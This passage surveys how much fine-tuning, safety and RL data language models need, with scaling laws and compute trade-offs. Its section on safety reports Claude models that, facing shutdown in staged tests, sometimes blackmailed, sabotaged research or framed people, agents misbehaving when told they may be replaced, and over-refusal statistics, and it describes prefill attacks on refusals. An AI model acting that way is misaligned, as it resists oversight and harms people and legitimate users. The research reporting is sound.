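Their evidence on new facts is more direct. They fine-tuned two models on 100 news events that happened after the base model's training data ended. The base model then correctly answered 37% of questions that required combining an event with another fact. A model that had first trained on 2,700 question-answering examples, none of which mentioned the events, correctly answered 55%.

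### Competition maths from a few hundred examples

Some teams have trained strong mathematical reasoners on very little data, which is surprising if accuracy keeps improving with more. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 817 problems with long worked solutions. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, rose from 16.5% to 57.1%. The same model reached only 50.2% when trained instead on 114,000 examples with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and fell to 6.5% when trained on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath.

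The model s1-32B is the same Qwen model fine-tuned on 1,000 reasoning examples. Fine-tuning on all 59,000 examples in the pool brought no substantial gain. The choice of examples mattered, though. Picking 1,000 at random, or only for length or only for variety, lowered the AIME score by about 30% on average.

These counts leave out most of the work that went into training the models. Alibaba had already pretrained the Qwen model on a great deal of mathematics and then trained it to follow instructions. Ye and colleagues chose their 817 problems from tens of millions of candidates, using other models to find those hard even for strong systems. Some solutions came from human experts and others from DeepSeek-R1, which had itself been trained with large-scale reinforcement learning.

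The results depended heavily on the starting model. When Ye and colleagues trained the older Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same 817 examples, it scored 10.0% on AIME, compared with 57.1% for the newer model. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the older model scored 60.4% and the newer one 94.8%. The two models have the same architecture and number of parameters, but Alibaba had improved the newer model's pretraining data, especially in maths and code. Ye and colleagues say this supports their hypothesis that the number of examples a model needs depends on what it already knows and on the quality of the demonstrations, rather than on how hard the task is. The comparison is suggestive, but the two models also differed in their post-training.

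The quality of the solutions also mattered. With the same 500 problems, training on the best-explained solutions instead of the worst raised the AIME score by about 15 points. Using harder problems raised it by about 16 points, but the team drew its hardest set from past AIME papers, so the model may have benefited from training on the type of problem in the test.

Reinforcement learning can work with even fewer problems. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained the small Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single maths problem. Its MATH500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, about the same as after training on roughly 1,200 problems. However, all but 8.6 points of that gain came from correcting the answer format. "One example" also understates the amount of training, because the model attempts the problem thousands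 of times.

Later work raised the possibility that the test questions were already in the Qwen models' training data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 problem. The model completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. It never did so on newer problems. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning with *random* rewards raised the same Qwen model's MATH500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so most of that gain must have come from drawing on what the model had already learned.

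Contamination probably doesn't explain all of LIMO's gain. The 2024 AIME problems were public months before Alibaba released Qwen2.5, but Ye and colleagues also tested on a Chinese high-school competition held in September 2024, the month of the release, and the score rose from 27.3% to 75.4%. That test has fewer than 50 problems, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. The small-data results are good evidence that a few hundred examples can make a well-prepared model reason at length, but they don't show that so few would be enough for a different model or for a subject that its pretraining barely covered.

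### Choosing which examples to keep

If the choice of examples matters this much, a developer would like to make it automatically. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, score an example by how much it helps the model with related ones. They start from a measure of difficulty,

$$\mathrm{IFD}(y \mid x) = \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y)},$$

where $\mathrm{PPL}$ is perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the model finds the response $y$, with the instruction $x$ or without it. They then put the candidate example in the prompt as a demonstration and measure how far the difficulty of several related examples falls. The examples that lower it most go into the training set, unless they are too similar to ones already there.

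Han and Huang trained two models on the best 10% of two instruction datasets. The selected data beat the full data on most tests, which suggests that the full sets contain a lot of repetition and noise. Maths was a partial exception. Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.4% on GSM8K, a maths test, after training on all of WizardLM, which includes harder multi-step tasks, and 52.8% after training on the selected tenth. With the simpler Alpaca-GPT4 data, it scored 47.5% after training on the full set and 55.2% after training on the selection. Extra examples may therefore be worth keeping when they contain reasoning that the model still needs. The main comparison doesn't include a random 10%, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the selection rather than from training on less data.

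Difficult examples were not especially useful as demonstrations. In Alpaca-GPT4, the most difficult tenth and the most helpful tenth shared 10.1% of their examples, about what chance would produce.

A much simpler measure may also work. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, compared four measures of quality. For each measure, they sorted datasets by score, split them into thirds with equal numbers of tokens and trained a separate model on each third. The best predictor was the length of the response divided by the length of the prompt. SFT computes its loss over the response alone, so an example with a long prompt and a one-letter answer uses many tokens but teaches little. The researchers ran each experiment only once, with models of 8 and 9 billion parameters, and looked only at early training. They also warn that filtering on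 this ratio could remove short answers that are correct and useful.

### Tasks that keep improving with more data

Software agents need far more data, because they have to explore a codebase, edit files, run tests and recover from their own mistakes over dozens of steps. In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on successful sessions recorded from two stronger models. As the number of training samples grew from zero to 60,000, the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks it solved rose from 6.2% to 57.8%. The score grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples and began to flatten after 48,000. The number of steps the model took per task also fell, from 115 to about 94.

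The data may have had a smaller effect than these figures suggest. The team reports the 6.2% under a different agent framework from the 57.8%, so the software around the model may account for part of the rise. The samples may also include repeats. The team lists about 12,600 sessions left after filtering and trained for five epochs (passes through the data), which comes to about 63,000 samples. If the team counted samples this way, the curve partly measures longer training on the same sessions. Removing the tasks that the stronger models always or never solved also raised the final score, from 54.2% to 57.8%.

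In *Learning to Learn from Context*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found steady gains on another difficult skill, answering questions that depend on rules and facts in a long document. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on subsets of 100 to 9,625 examples. Its score on CL-bench, a test of this skill, rose from 13.7% before this training to 20.2% with 1,000 examples and 22.8% with all 9,625, with no sign of levelling off.

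The source of the answers mattered as much as their number. All of those answers came from one model, Qwen3.8. When the team had another model, Kimi-K3, answer the same questions, training on the full set gave only 19.7%, lower than the result from 1,000 examples with Qwen3.8's answers. Kimi-K3 scores higher than Qwen3.8 on CL-bench, so a stronger model's answers are not always better for training.

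Performance on other recent tasks levels off early as training data grows. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), a model has to extract what different texts agree on, what they disagree on and what only one of them contains. Fine-tuning Qwen3 8B on 10% of the training data produced a large improvement, and using more than 25% brought only modest further gains. This is probably because a general-purpose model can already find and compare statements, and mostly needs to learn what counts as agreement or conflict in this task. The Qwen coding model, by contrast, rarely finished a software task before fine-tuning.

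### Laws linking the base model to the amount of data

Two scaling laws describe how a better base model can replace fine-tuning data. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained models on English text and then fine-tuned them on the programming language Python. They compared each one with a model of the same size that had learned only from Python, and asked how much more Python the second model would need to reach the same loss. They call this amount the effective data transferred, $D_T$. When fine-tuning data is scarce, it follows

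$$D_T = k\,D_F^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta},$$

where $D_F$ is the amount of fine-tuning data in characters, $N$ is the number of parameters, and the fitted constants are $k = 1.9 \times 10^4$, $\alpha = 0.18$ and $\beta = 0.38$.

Take a model with 100 million parameters and a million characters of Python. Then

$$D_T = 1.9\times10^4 \times (10^6)^{0.18} \times (10^8)^{0.38} \approx 2.5\times10^8.$$

Pretraining on text was therefore equivalent to about 250 million characters of Python, or 250 times the fine-tuning data. With ten times as much fine-tuning data, $D_T$ would rise by only half, to about 380 million characters, or 38 times the fine-tuning data, so pretraining matters most when examples are scarce. With ten times as many parameters instead, $D_T$ would rise to about 600 million characters. A developer would need about 130 times as much fine-tuning data to get the same increase from data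 alone.

The content of the pretraining data also mattered. When half of it was code in languages other than Python, the constants changed to $k = 2.1 \times 10^5$ and $\alpha = 0.096$. This raises $D_T$ in the example above to about 870 million characters, more than three times the amount with text alone.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, fitted a joint law for translation and summarisation with models of 1 to 16 billion parameters:

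$$\hat L(X, D_f) = \frac{A}{X^{\alpha}\,D_f^{\beta}} + E.$$

$\hat L$ is the predicted loss after fine-tuning, and $D_f$ is the amount of fine-tuning data. $X$ can be the model's size, the amount of pretraining data or the number of parameters that fine-tuning adds. $E$ is the loss that would remain however large $X$ and $D_f$ became, and $A$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the task. They are separate from the constants in the transfer law.

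The two factors multiply, so a developer can trade one for the other. If $X$ doubles, reaching the same loss takes $2^{-\alpha/\beta}$ times as much fine-tuning data, which is half as much if the exponents are equal and about 71% as much if $\alpha$ is half of $\beta$. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that enlarging the model helped more than adding pretraining data, and that adding fine-tuning parameters generally helped little.

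Both laws predict loss, which limits their use for alignment. While training LIMA, Zhou and colleagues saw the loss on unseen answers rise as the model's own answers improved, so they chose a checkpoint by hand using 50 test prompts. Neither law accounts for the quality of the examples, which made a large difference in several of the studies above. A developer can use the laws to estimate how many fewer examples a larger or better-matched base model might need, but has to run an experiment to find the actual number.

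### Estimating how many examples a behaviour needs

Wu, Xiao and colleagues trained the same starting model on nested subsets of the training data, where each subset contains all of the smaller ones, and plotted the results. Most developers could copy this method.

1. Choose a separate test for each behaviour, and use direct checks where possible. A program can check format and a known answer can check maths, while tone may need human judges. Remove training examples that overlap with the tests.
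2. Shuffle the data once and take the first 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and so on. Using nested subsets means that each larger run only adds examples and doesn't also swap the old ones for others.
3. Train a fresh copy of the starting model on each subset. Test the untrained model as well, with the same prompt and the same surrounding software.
4. Plot each behaviour's score against the logarithm of the number of examples.
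5. Stop collecting data for a behaviour when fresh examples no longer raise its score by more than the noise, or when the gain isn't worth the cost.

A single curve for overall quality would hide differences in how many examples each behaviour needs. A developer who measures each behaviour separately might find that formatting levels off at 100 examples while maths is still improving at 7,500, and could then spend the rest of the budget on maths.

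Results from the smallest subsets can be misleading. *Improving Information Extraction with Learned Queries* (2026) reports that Qwen3 8B did worse than before after fine-tuning on 10% of two small datasets, about 60 and 220 examples, but better than before after fine-tuning on all the data. Repeating the smallest runs with different random samples would show how much of the drop is due to chance.

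Noise could also hide a small continuing gain after 48,000 samples, where Song and colleagues saw scores flatten. On a test of 500 tasks, a score near 58% has a standard error of about 2.2 points.

Evidence conflicts on how many epochs to train for. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) recommends adding fresh examples and stopping at about two epochs. In one of its experiments, Qwen3 8B's score on a test of following precise instructions fell from 73% after two epochs to 34% after eight. But *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that models trained on long reasoning solutions, with the total number of updates fixed, did better on maths and science tests when they saw fewer examples more times. The two results come from different kinds of data and different tests, so both could be right. A developer can check which applies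 by comparing a run that repeats one subset of the data with a run of the same length that adds new examples to that subset. If the two score the same, more data probably won't help, though more training still may.

When more examples of one kind stop improving a model, other kinds may still help. In LIMA, smaller models gained nothing from more Stack Exchange answers, but adding 30 dialogues greatly improved the full model's conversations. A few hundred examples with new kinds of prompts or from a different teacher are worth trying before concluding that a behaviour can't be improved further.

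If the curve is still rising, its slope gives a rough estimate of how many more examples the next improvement would take. The CL-bench score of Wu, Xiao and colleagues' model rose by 2.6 points to 22.8% between 1,000 and 9,625 examples, or about 0.8 points per doubling. At that rate, another 9,625 examples would raise it to about 23.6%. The team instead ran reinforcement learning on its existing prompts and reached 24.6%.

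## How much data teaches refusal and good conduct

Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 training examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests. Each response refused some or all of the request and explained why. Zhou and colleagues tested LIMA on 30 sensitive prompts. It responded safely to 80% of them, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It refused to give a celebrity's address, for example, but was more likely to answer unsafely when the malicious intent was implicit.

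A sample of 10 is tiny, and a result of six out of 10 is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 30% and 80%. Even so, 13 examples clearly weren't enough, because an assistant that helps 4 in 10 malicious users isn't safe to release. Occasionally forgetting a numbered list is less serious, since the assistant is still useful.

### A few hundred refusals, and too many

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment on how the amount of safety data affects a model's behavior. The team fine-tuned LLaMA 7B and two similar models on 20,000 general instructions plus 100 to 2,000 harmful ones. GPT-3.5 wrote the responses to the harmful instructions, and most were refusals. When the team checked answers to malicious instructions after training without safety examples, 44 of the first 50 were unsafe. Adding 100 safety examples lowered the harm scores,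 and adding 500 to 1,000 lowered them substantially. Scores on ordinary benchmarks barely changed.

But the model trained with 2,000 safety examples was overly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless XSTest questions that resemble harmful ones (one asks where to shoot a photo). Refusing a harmless request is called false refusal, or over-refusal. Safety examples made up only 9% of this model's training data. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the data contained too few harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

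The wording of the examples mattered too. Training on harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, protected the model less against harmful instructions, such as a demand for a step-by-step guide to doing it. The models could evidently identify hateful claims as objectionable, since they tended to disagree with them when asked for an opinion, but some still wrote arguments for the same claims on request.

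Later work found similar limits. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that extra safety examples bring diminishing safety gains and more false refusals. *DataRx* (2026) describes cases where adding safety data made a model easier to attack, possibly because the examples covered too few kinds of risk and the model overfitted to them.

The proportion of safety data can matter as much as the number of safety examples. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model whose harmful seed prompts were increased from 50 to 465 without adding general data. The general share of the mix fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and false refusals nearly doubled. Restoring the general share fixed most of the problem, but the model still turned away some people who wanted to help a friend in crisis until it was trained on more examples of good answers to such requests.

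### What a refusal should contain

A typical refusal in a training set opens with a stock apology and then gives a reason. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 general examples plus a set of harmful requests, varying only the responses to the harmful requests. Some models were trained on the apology alone, some on the apology followed by the reason, and some on the reason alone. The table gives the share of XSTest's harmless questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered.

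| Safety examples | Refusal sentence only | Sentence and reason | Reason only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48% | 39% | 71% |
| 512 | 32% | 37% | 75% |
| 1,024 | 24% | 36% | 71% |
| 2,048 | 16% | 35% | 70% |

Training on reasons alone gave the fewest false refusals at every size, and did the same for the other three models. For example, when a user asks how to blow up a balloon, the Llama model trained on complete refusals apologises and declines to help, while the one trained only on reasons lists the steps. When asked about blowing up a house, the model trained on reasons replies that this is illegal and dangerous.

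At 2,048 examples, two-thirds of Llama's training data was safety data, yet the reason-only version answered about as many harmless questions as it had with 256. The refusal-sentence version got steadily worse. So at least part of the harm that researchers had earlier blamed on too much safety data came from repeating the same kind of sentence. Repetition doesn't explain all of it, since the reason-only versions of the other three models lost 7 to 11 points between the smallest and largest sets.

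A fixed opening can make a model answer fewer harmless questions even if the opening has nothing to do with refusing. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reason, the share of harmless questions that Llama answered fell from 71% to 44%. Using 15 different refusal sentences instead of one raised the share from 39% to 55%, still well below the share with reasons alone. Kim and Kim attribute this to the model learning to link a stock opening with risky-looking words in the request, so that "shoot" or "kill" is enough to trigger the opening. Reasons also teach more when they name the act, for example by calling counterfeiting illegal rather than "this kind of behavior". Such reasons raised Llama's share to 80%.

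Models trained only on reasons can be somewhat more likely to comply with malicious instructions than models trained on sentences and reasons together. With 512 examples, Mistral 7B complied with 12% of the requests in one set of malicious instructions after reason-only training, compared with 3% after training on both. With 2,048 examples, none of the four reason-only models complied with more than 4%. The grading also counted helpful answers with a warning attached as refusals, so the false-refusal rates are higher than most users would judge them to be.

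Keeping the refusal sentence but putting the reasoning before it also works. In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 15 base models on 1,800 general examples and 200 harmful requests. When GPT-4's reflections on each request came before the refusal, Llama 2 70B answered 96% of XSTest's harmless questions, up from 64% without the reflections, and was no more likely to answer harmful ones.

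Another remedy is to train on harmless requests that look harmful. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a dataset called LIS from 1,200 harmful requests and 1,200 harmless lookalikes. They chose the harmful ones using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret, such as one for biological weapons. They picked requests that together activated as many safety-related features as possible for their length. The table shows how one Llama 3.1 8B model did after training on LIS, parts of it, or two larger public datasets.

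| Training data | Examples | Safe responses to harmful requests | Harmless lookalikes answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIS | 2,400 | 95.6% | 72.3% |
| LIS method, harmful requests only | 2,400 | 97.9% | 43.5% |
| LIS method, harmless lookalikes only | 2,400 | 72.6% | 81.9% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, random sample | 2,400 | 97.7% | 48.0% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all | 19,000 | 98.0% | 50.8% |
| WildJailbreak, random sample | 2,400 | 82.3% | 63.2% |
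| WildJailbreak, all | 262,000 | 89.3% | 71.5% |

Using eight times as much TRIDENT-Edge data made almost no difference, while replacing half of the harmful requests with lookalikes made a large difference. The amount of data did matter for WildJailbreak, which draws on the many tricks that real users have tried. The full set improved both measures by 7 or 8 points over a small sample.

### What a low rate of harmful answers can hide

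Safety tests cover a small part of what users might ask. Kim and Kim's reason-only Llama model complied with 2% of the blunt requests in AdvBench but 25% of the requests in HarmBench, a broader test. A developer who used only AdvBench would have concluded that the model needed little more safety training. Even if a model passes all 100 prompts in a test, its true failure rate could still be up to about 3%.

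Counting refusals can also mislead. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compares how often models comply with harmful requests and how often their responses are actually harmful. Compliance was generally higher, because a model can engage with a request without saying anything dangerous. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the two measures often moved in opposite directions during fine-tuning, so counting refusals would have made the model look less safe while its answers were becoming less harmful.

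*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argued that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, measured this on harmful requests by comparing Llama 3.1 8B's next-token probabilities before and after post-training. The KL divergence between them was about 1.8 at the start of the response and fell to about 0.5 later on.

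That decline does little harm when a response opens with a refusal, since even a base model will usually continue one. It becomes a problem in a prefill attack, where the attacker writes the first few words of a compliant response and the model continues from there. Ordinary refusal examples don't prepare the model for this, because none of them shows a response that starts to comply and then refuses. Prefills of four tokens succeeded 47.5% of the time against the post-trained Llama model. When Bach and colleagues penalised tokens that the base model favoured more than the post-trained one, the rate fell to 0.2%, with little change on most ability tests.

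Bach and colleagues argue that training itself causes the shallowness by sending a stronger learning signal to early tokens than to late ones. Changing the training can reduce it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that presenting preference data in stages suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO, and made the models more resistant to prefill attacks. So two models can score equally well on direct requests but behave very differently once a response has started to go wrong.

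A deeper problem is that the same good behaviour can come from different motives. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, showed this by training two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on different documents explaining the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to affordability, and the other's to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on identical chats about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

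Testing the models only on cheese could not have shown which value each had learned. Refusals are ambiguous in the same way. A model may decline to describe a bomb because people could get hurt or because the word "bomb" appeared, and a test full of bomb questions can't distinguish the two reasons. They lead to different behavior when a harmful request avoids the usual words, or when the model is working as an agent and nobody has made a harmful request.

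### Safety data that carries over to unfamiliar situations

Nearly all of the harmlessness training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. That had been enough for chatbots. But when researchers gave the models email access, a goal and news that they would soon be shut down, the models sometimes resorted to blackmail.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training data that would fix this. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 on honeypots, which are staged situations where the model can advance its goal by doing something wrong. The three kinds they used gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before further training, the model misbehaved 22% of the time.

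The team first trained the model on situations very like the test. They generated about 10,000 honeypot transcripts (30 million tokens) and kept only those in which the model behaved well, but this reduced the rate of misbehavior only to 15%. The researchers then generated new responses with a system prompt that asked for careful ethical thinking, and removed that prompt before training. The actions were as good as before, but the model now explained what was wrong with the alternative. Training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3%, and expanding the set to 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

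A less similar dataset, 28 times smaller, also brought the honeypot rate down to about 1%. It contained 3 million tokens, about four times as much text as LIMA, and consisted of chats in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. The model has no tools in these chats and nothing of its own at stake. Training on them also gave a better result than the larger dataset on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour.

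The team's other tests suggest that the dataset worked because of the quality of its answers, not because advice is an especially good subject for safety data. In the last step of making the dataset, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave. Without that step, training on advice about the same sort of dilemma gave a honeypot rate of 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

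Variety also helped in reinforcement learning. The team added descriptions of unneeded tools to its usual harmful chat requests and made the system prompts more varied. The users' requests stayed the same, yet performance on the honeypots improved faster. The gain was small but took little effort to get.

Training directly on the test situation lowered the honeypot score without improving the team's wider measures of misalignment, so it mainly made the problem harder to see. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on synthetic honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in tests, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

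Anthropic ran all these experiments, mostly on two sizes of model, and wrote both the training data and the tests. Kutasov and colleagues say that a near-zero score on their honeypots doesn't rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere, and that this training wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat in reinforcement-learning tasks that reward cheating.

Li, Wichers and colleagues have more direct evidence on quantity from experiments on Qwen models. They varied the number of alignment chats from 1,250 to 80,000 and tested the models as email agents that discover they may be replaced. Models that had first trained on 41 million tokens of documents explaining the intended conduct needed 10 to 60 times fewer chats to reach the same rate of misbehaviour. Without the documents, Qwen3-32B could reach a near-zero rate only with very many chats that also showed the model's reasoning. It is not settled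 whether such documents work in general. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes mixed evidence, and in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* the effects tended to disappear after reasoning training.

They also compared bare rules with rules accompanied by explanations. After learning bare rules, a Qwen2.5 model distorted its own safety policy to justify doing harm in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and explaining the purpose of each rule reduced it to 2%.

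### Setting the amount

A reasonable starting point for teaching a model to refuse openly harmful requests is 200 to 1,000 safety examples, since several of these experiments got large improvements in that range. Most of the models had 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the tests were mostly simple. No comparable figure exists for good conduct in unfamiliar situations, where 3 million tokens of one dataset worked as well as 85 million of another.

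A developer can train models on sets of increasing size, as for any other behaviour, but should take three measurements on every model. The first is the rate of harmful answers, including answers to disguised requests and to prefills. The second is the rate of false refusals on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The third is conduct in a kind of situation that the training data leaves out, such as work with tools if all the examples are chats. The developer has to keep that kind of situation out of training, or the test will stop being informative. The developer should also repeat all three measurements after any later training, because it can weaken refusals.

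Together, the measurements suggest how to change the training set. If false refusals rise, the set probably needs more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, more general data, or fewer stock apologies. These changes should be tried before removing safety examples. If the model still has trouble only in unfamiliar situations, adding new kinds of situations and better explanations is more promising than adding more refusals.

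No amount of data will be best on every measure, so the developer also has to decide how bad each kind of error is. Li, Yu and colleagues rank datasets by a score that weights safety and helpfulness equally, and LIS ranks first. In their results for Qwen3.5 9B, the model trained on LIS would give about 97 unsafe responses to 1,000 harmful requests and refuse about 159 of 1,000 harmless requests that resemble them. After training on all of TRIDENT-Edge, it would give about 28 unsafe responses and 404 false refusals. The larger dataset therefore prevents one unsafe response for every 3.5 extra false refusals. Those extra refusals are well worth accepting to prevent help with a weapon, but not to prevent a rude joke.

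## Dividing compute between pretraining and post-training

The size of a post-training dataset is a poor guide to what post-training costs. In SFT, the model reads each example a few times. In reinforcement learning (RL), it writes its own training text by attempting every problem repeatedly, so even a small set of problems can use a lot of compute. All of it comes out of one budget:

$$C_{\text{total}} = C_{\text{pt}} + C_{\text{SFT}} + C_{\text{RL}}.$$

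Researchers usually measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are individual additions and multiplications. Pretraining a model with $N$ parameters on $T$ tokens takes about $6NT$ FLOPs, and SFT also takes about $6N$ FLOPs per token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* estimates that RL takes about $10N$ FLOPs per token: $2N$ to generate the token, $2N$ to run the reference copy for the KL penalty, and $6N$ to update the model.

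If a model attempts a problem eight times and writes 3,000 tokens each time, this uses as much compute as pretraining on 40,000 tokens. At that rate, a run of 2,000 updates with 256 problems in each uses as much compute as pretraining on 20 billion tokens, even if the developer collected only a few thousand problems and reused them.

### How performance grows with reinforcement learning

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that performance follows an S-shaped curve as RL compute increases:

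$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}.$$

$R_C$ is the share of unseen problems that the model solves after $C$ units of RL compute, and $R_0$ is the share it solved before RL. $A$ is the share it would solve with unlimited RL compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of the gain from $R_0$ to $A$, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. If $B = 1$, the model makes 75% of that gain by $3C_{\text{mid}}$, and reaching 90% takes three times as much total RL compute, or $9C_{\text{mid}}$.

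The team used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on these experiments, mostly training an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted performance over the next 50,000. Training methods had different performance ceilings. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, while changing the order of the problems mostly affected how fast the model approached it. Some methods that did better with little compute did worse with a lot, so a developer should fit a curve before committing a large share of its compute to a method that looked good in a short trial.

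### A law that joins the two stages

This curve describes RL on one base model, so it can't show whether using the compute to improve the base model would have worked better. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* varies both pretraining and RL in its chess experiments. The researchers pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games from the website Lichess, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then ran RL on puzzles. The reward was 1 if the model found every correct move in a puzzle and 0 otherwise.

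Chess makes such a study affordable, because small models can play reasonably well and a program can check every move. Even so, the team's main RL runs used only four of the model sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters. Starting from checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining gave 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. A single law fitted their results:

$$R(C_{\text{RL}}, N, T) = f\big(L_{\text{pt}}(N,T)\big) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

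$R$ is the predicted share of puzzles that the model solves on one attempt. $N$ is the number of parameters, $T$ the number of pretraining tokens and $C_{\text{RL}}$ the RL compute. $L_{\text{pt}}$ is the pretraining loss on games the model hasn't seen. $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference amount of RL compute, which the team set at $10^{20}$ FLOPs. The function $f$ converts the pretraining loss into the score expected at that reference amount, and $g$ is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The fitted functions have the forms

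$$f(L) = a + b\,e^{-cL}, \qquad g(N,T) = p + q\log_{10}T + r\log_{10}N,$$

where $a$, $b$, $c$, $p$, $q$ and $r$ are constants. A lower pretraining loss raises $f$. More pretraining tokens raise $g$, so a model that has read more also improves faster during RL. A larger model improves slightly faster too.

For example, suppose a developer has $10^{20}$ FLOPs for a model of fixed size and ignores the small amount of compute that SFT uses. The values of $f$ and $g$ below are invented.

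| Pretraining / RL | $f$ | $g$ | $\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - 20$ | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% / 5% | 0.400 | 0.060 | −1.30 | 0.322 |
| 75% / 25% | 0.385 | 0.058 | −0.60 | 0.350 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.350 | 0.055 | −0.30 | 0.333 |

Raising the RL share from 5% to 25% multiplies RL compute by five and cuts pretraining compute by about a fifth, so the score rises. Raising it further to 50% doubles RL compute but cuts pretraining compute by a third, so the score falls.

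The law is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, while Khatri and colleagues' curve levels off. Most of the chess runs were too short to reach the flat part, so the team fitted a line to the part the runs covered. Extrapolating that line to very long RL would be a mistake. Only the 20-million-parameter runs lasted long enough for the team to estimate a ceiling, which ranged from 0.12 to 0.47 and was higher for checkpoints with lower pretraining loss.

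The law predicts well within the range of the data. When the team left out one run at a time and predicted it from the others, the typical error was about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out every 680-million-parameter run raised the error for that size to 0.048, so predictions for larger models are less reliable.

### The best split in the chess experiments

For the 20-million-parameter model, the best RL share rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. The team also used the law to estimate the best RL share for each model size at the budget where that size first becomes the best choice. These estimates rose from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to about 28% for a 680-million-parameter model.

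A short calculation helps to explain these shares. At the best split, an extra FLOP must be worth the same in either stage, or the developer could improve the score by moving compute. Let $s_{\text{pt}}$ and $s_{\text{RL}}$ be the rates at which the score rises for each tenfold increase in pretraining and in RL. An extra FLOP in a stage that already uses $C$ FLOPs then adds $s/(C\ln 10)$, so

$$\frac{C_{\text{RL}}}{C_{\text{pt}}} = \frac{s_{\text{RL}}}{s_{\text{pt}}}.$$

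An RL share of 20% therefore means the score is rising four times as fast per tenfold increase in pretraining as per tenfold increase in RL. At 28%, the ratio is about 2.6. The loss can't fall below a certain floor, so more pretraining eventually brings smaller gains, and a larger share for RL becomes worthwhile. But a weak base model gains little from RL, so the shift shouldn't come too early.

The predicted score is nearly flat around its peak, so a developer who misses the best split by a few percentage points loses very little.

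How the developer will use the model matters more. These shares are all for pass@1, or success on a single attempt. RL improved pass@16 much less. For the larger models, pass@16 barely changed during RL and sometimes fell slightly, and more pretraining was often a better use of the compute. This fits the earlier evidence that RL makes correct answers more frequent without reliably widening the set of problems a model can solve. A developer who can sample many answers and check them, as with code that has good tests, should probably spend more on pretraining than one whose users see a single answer.

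### How far the trend extends

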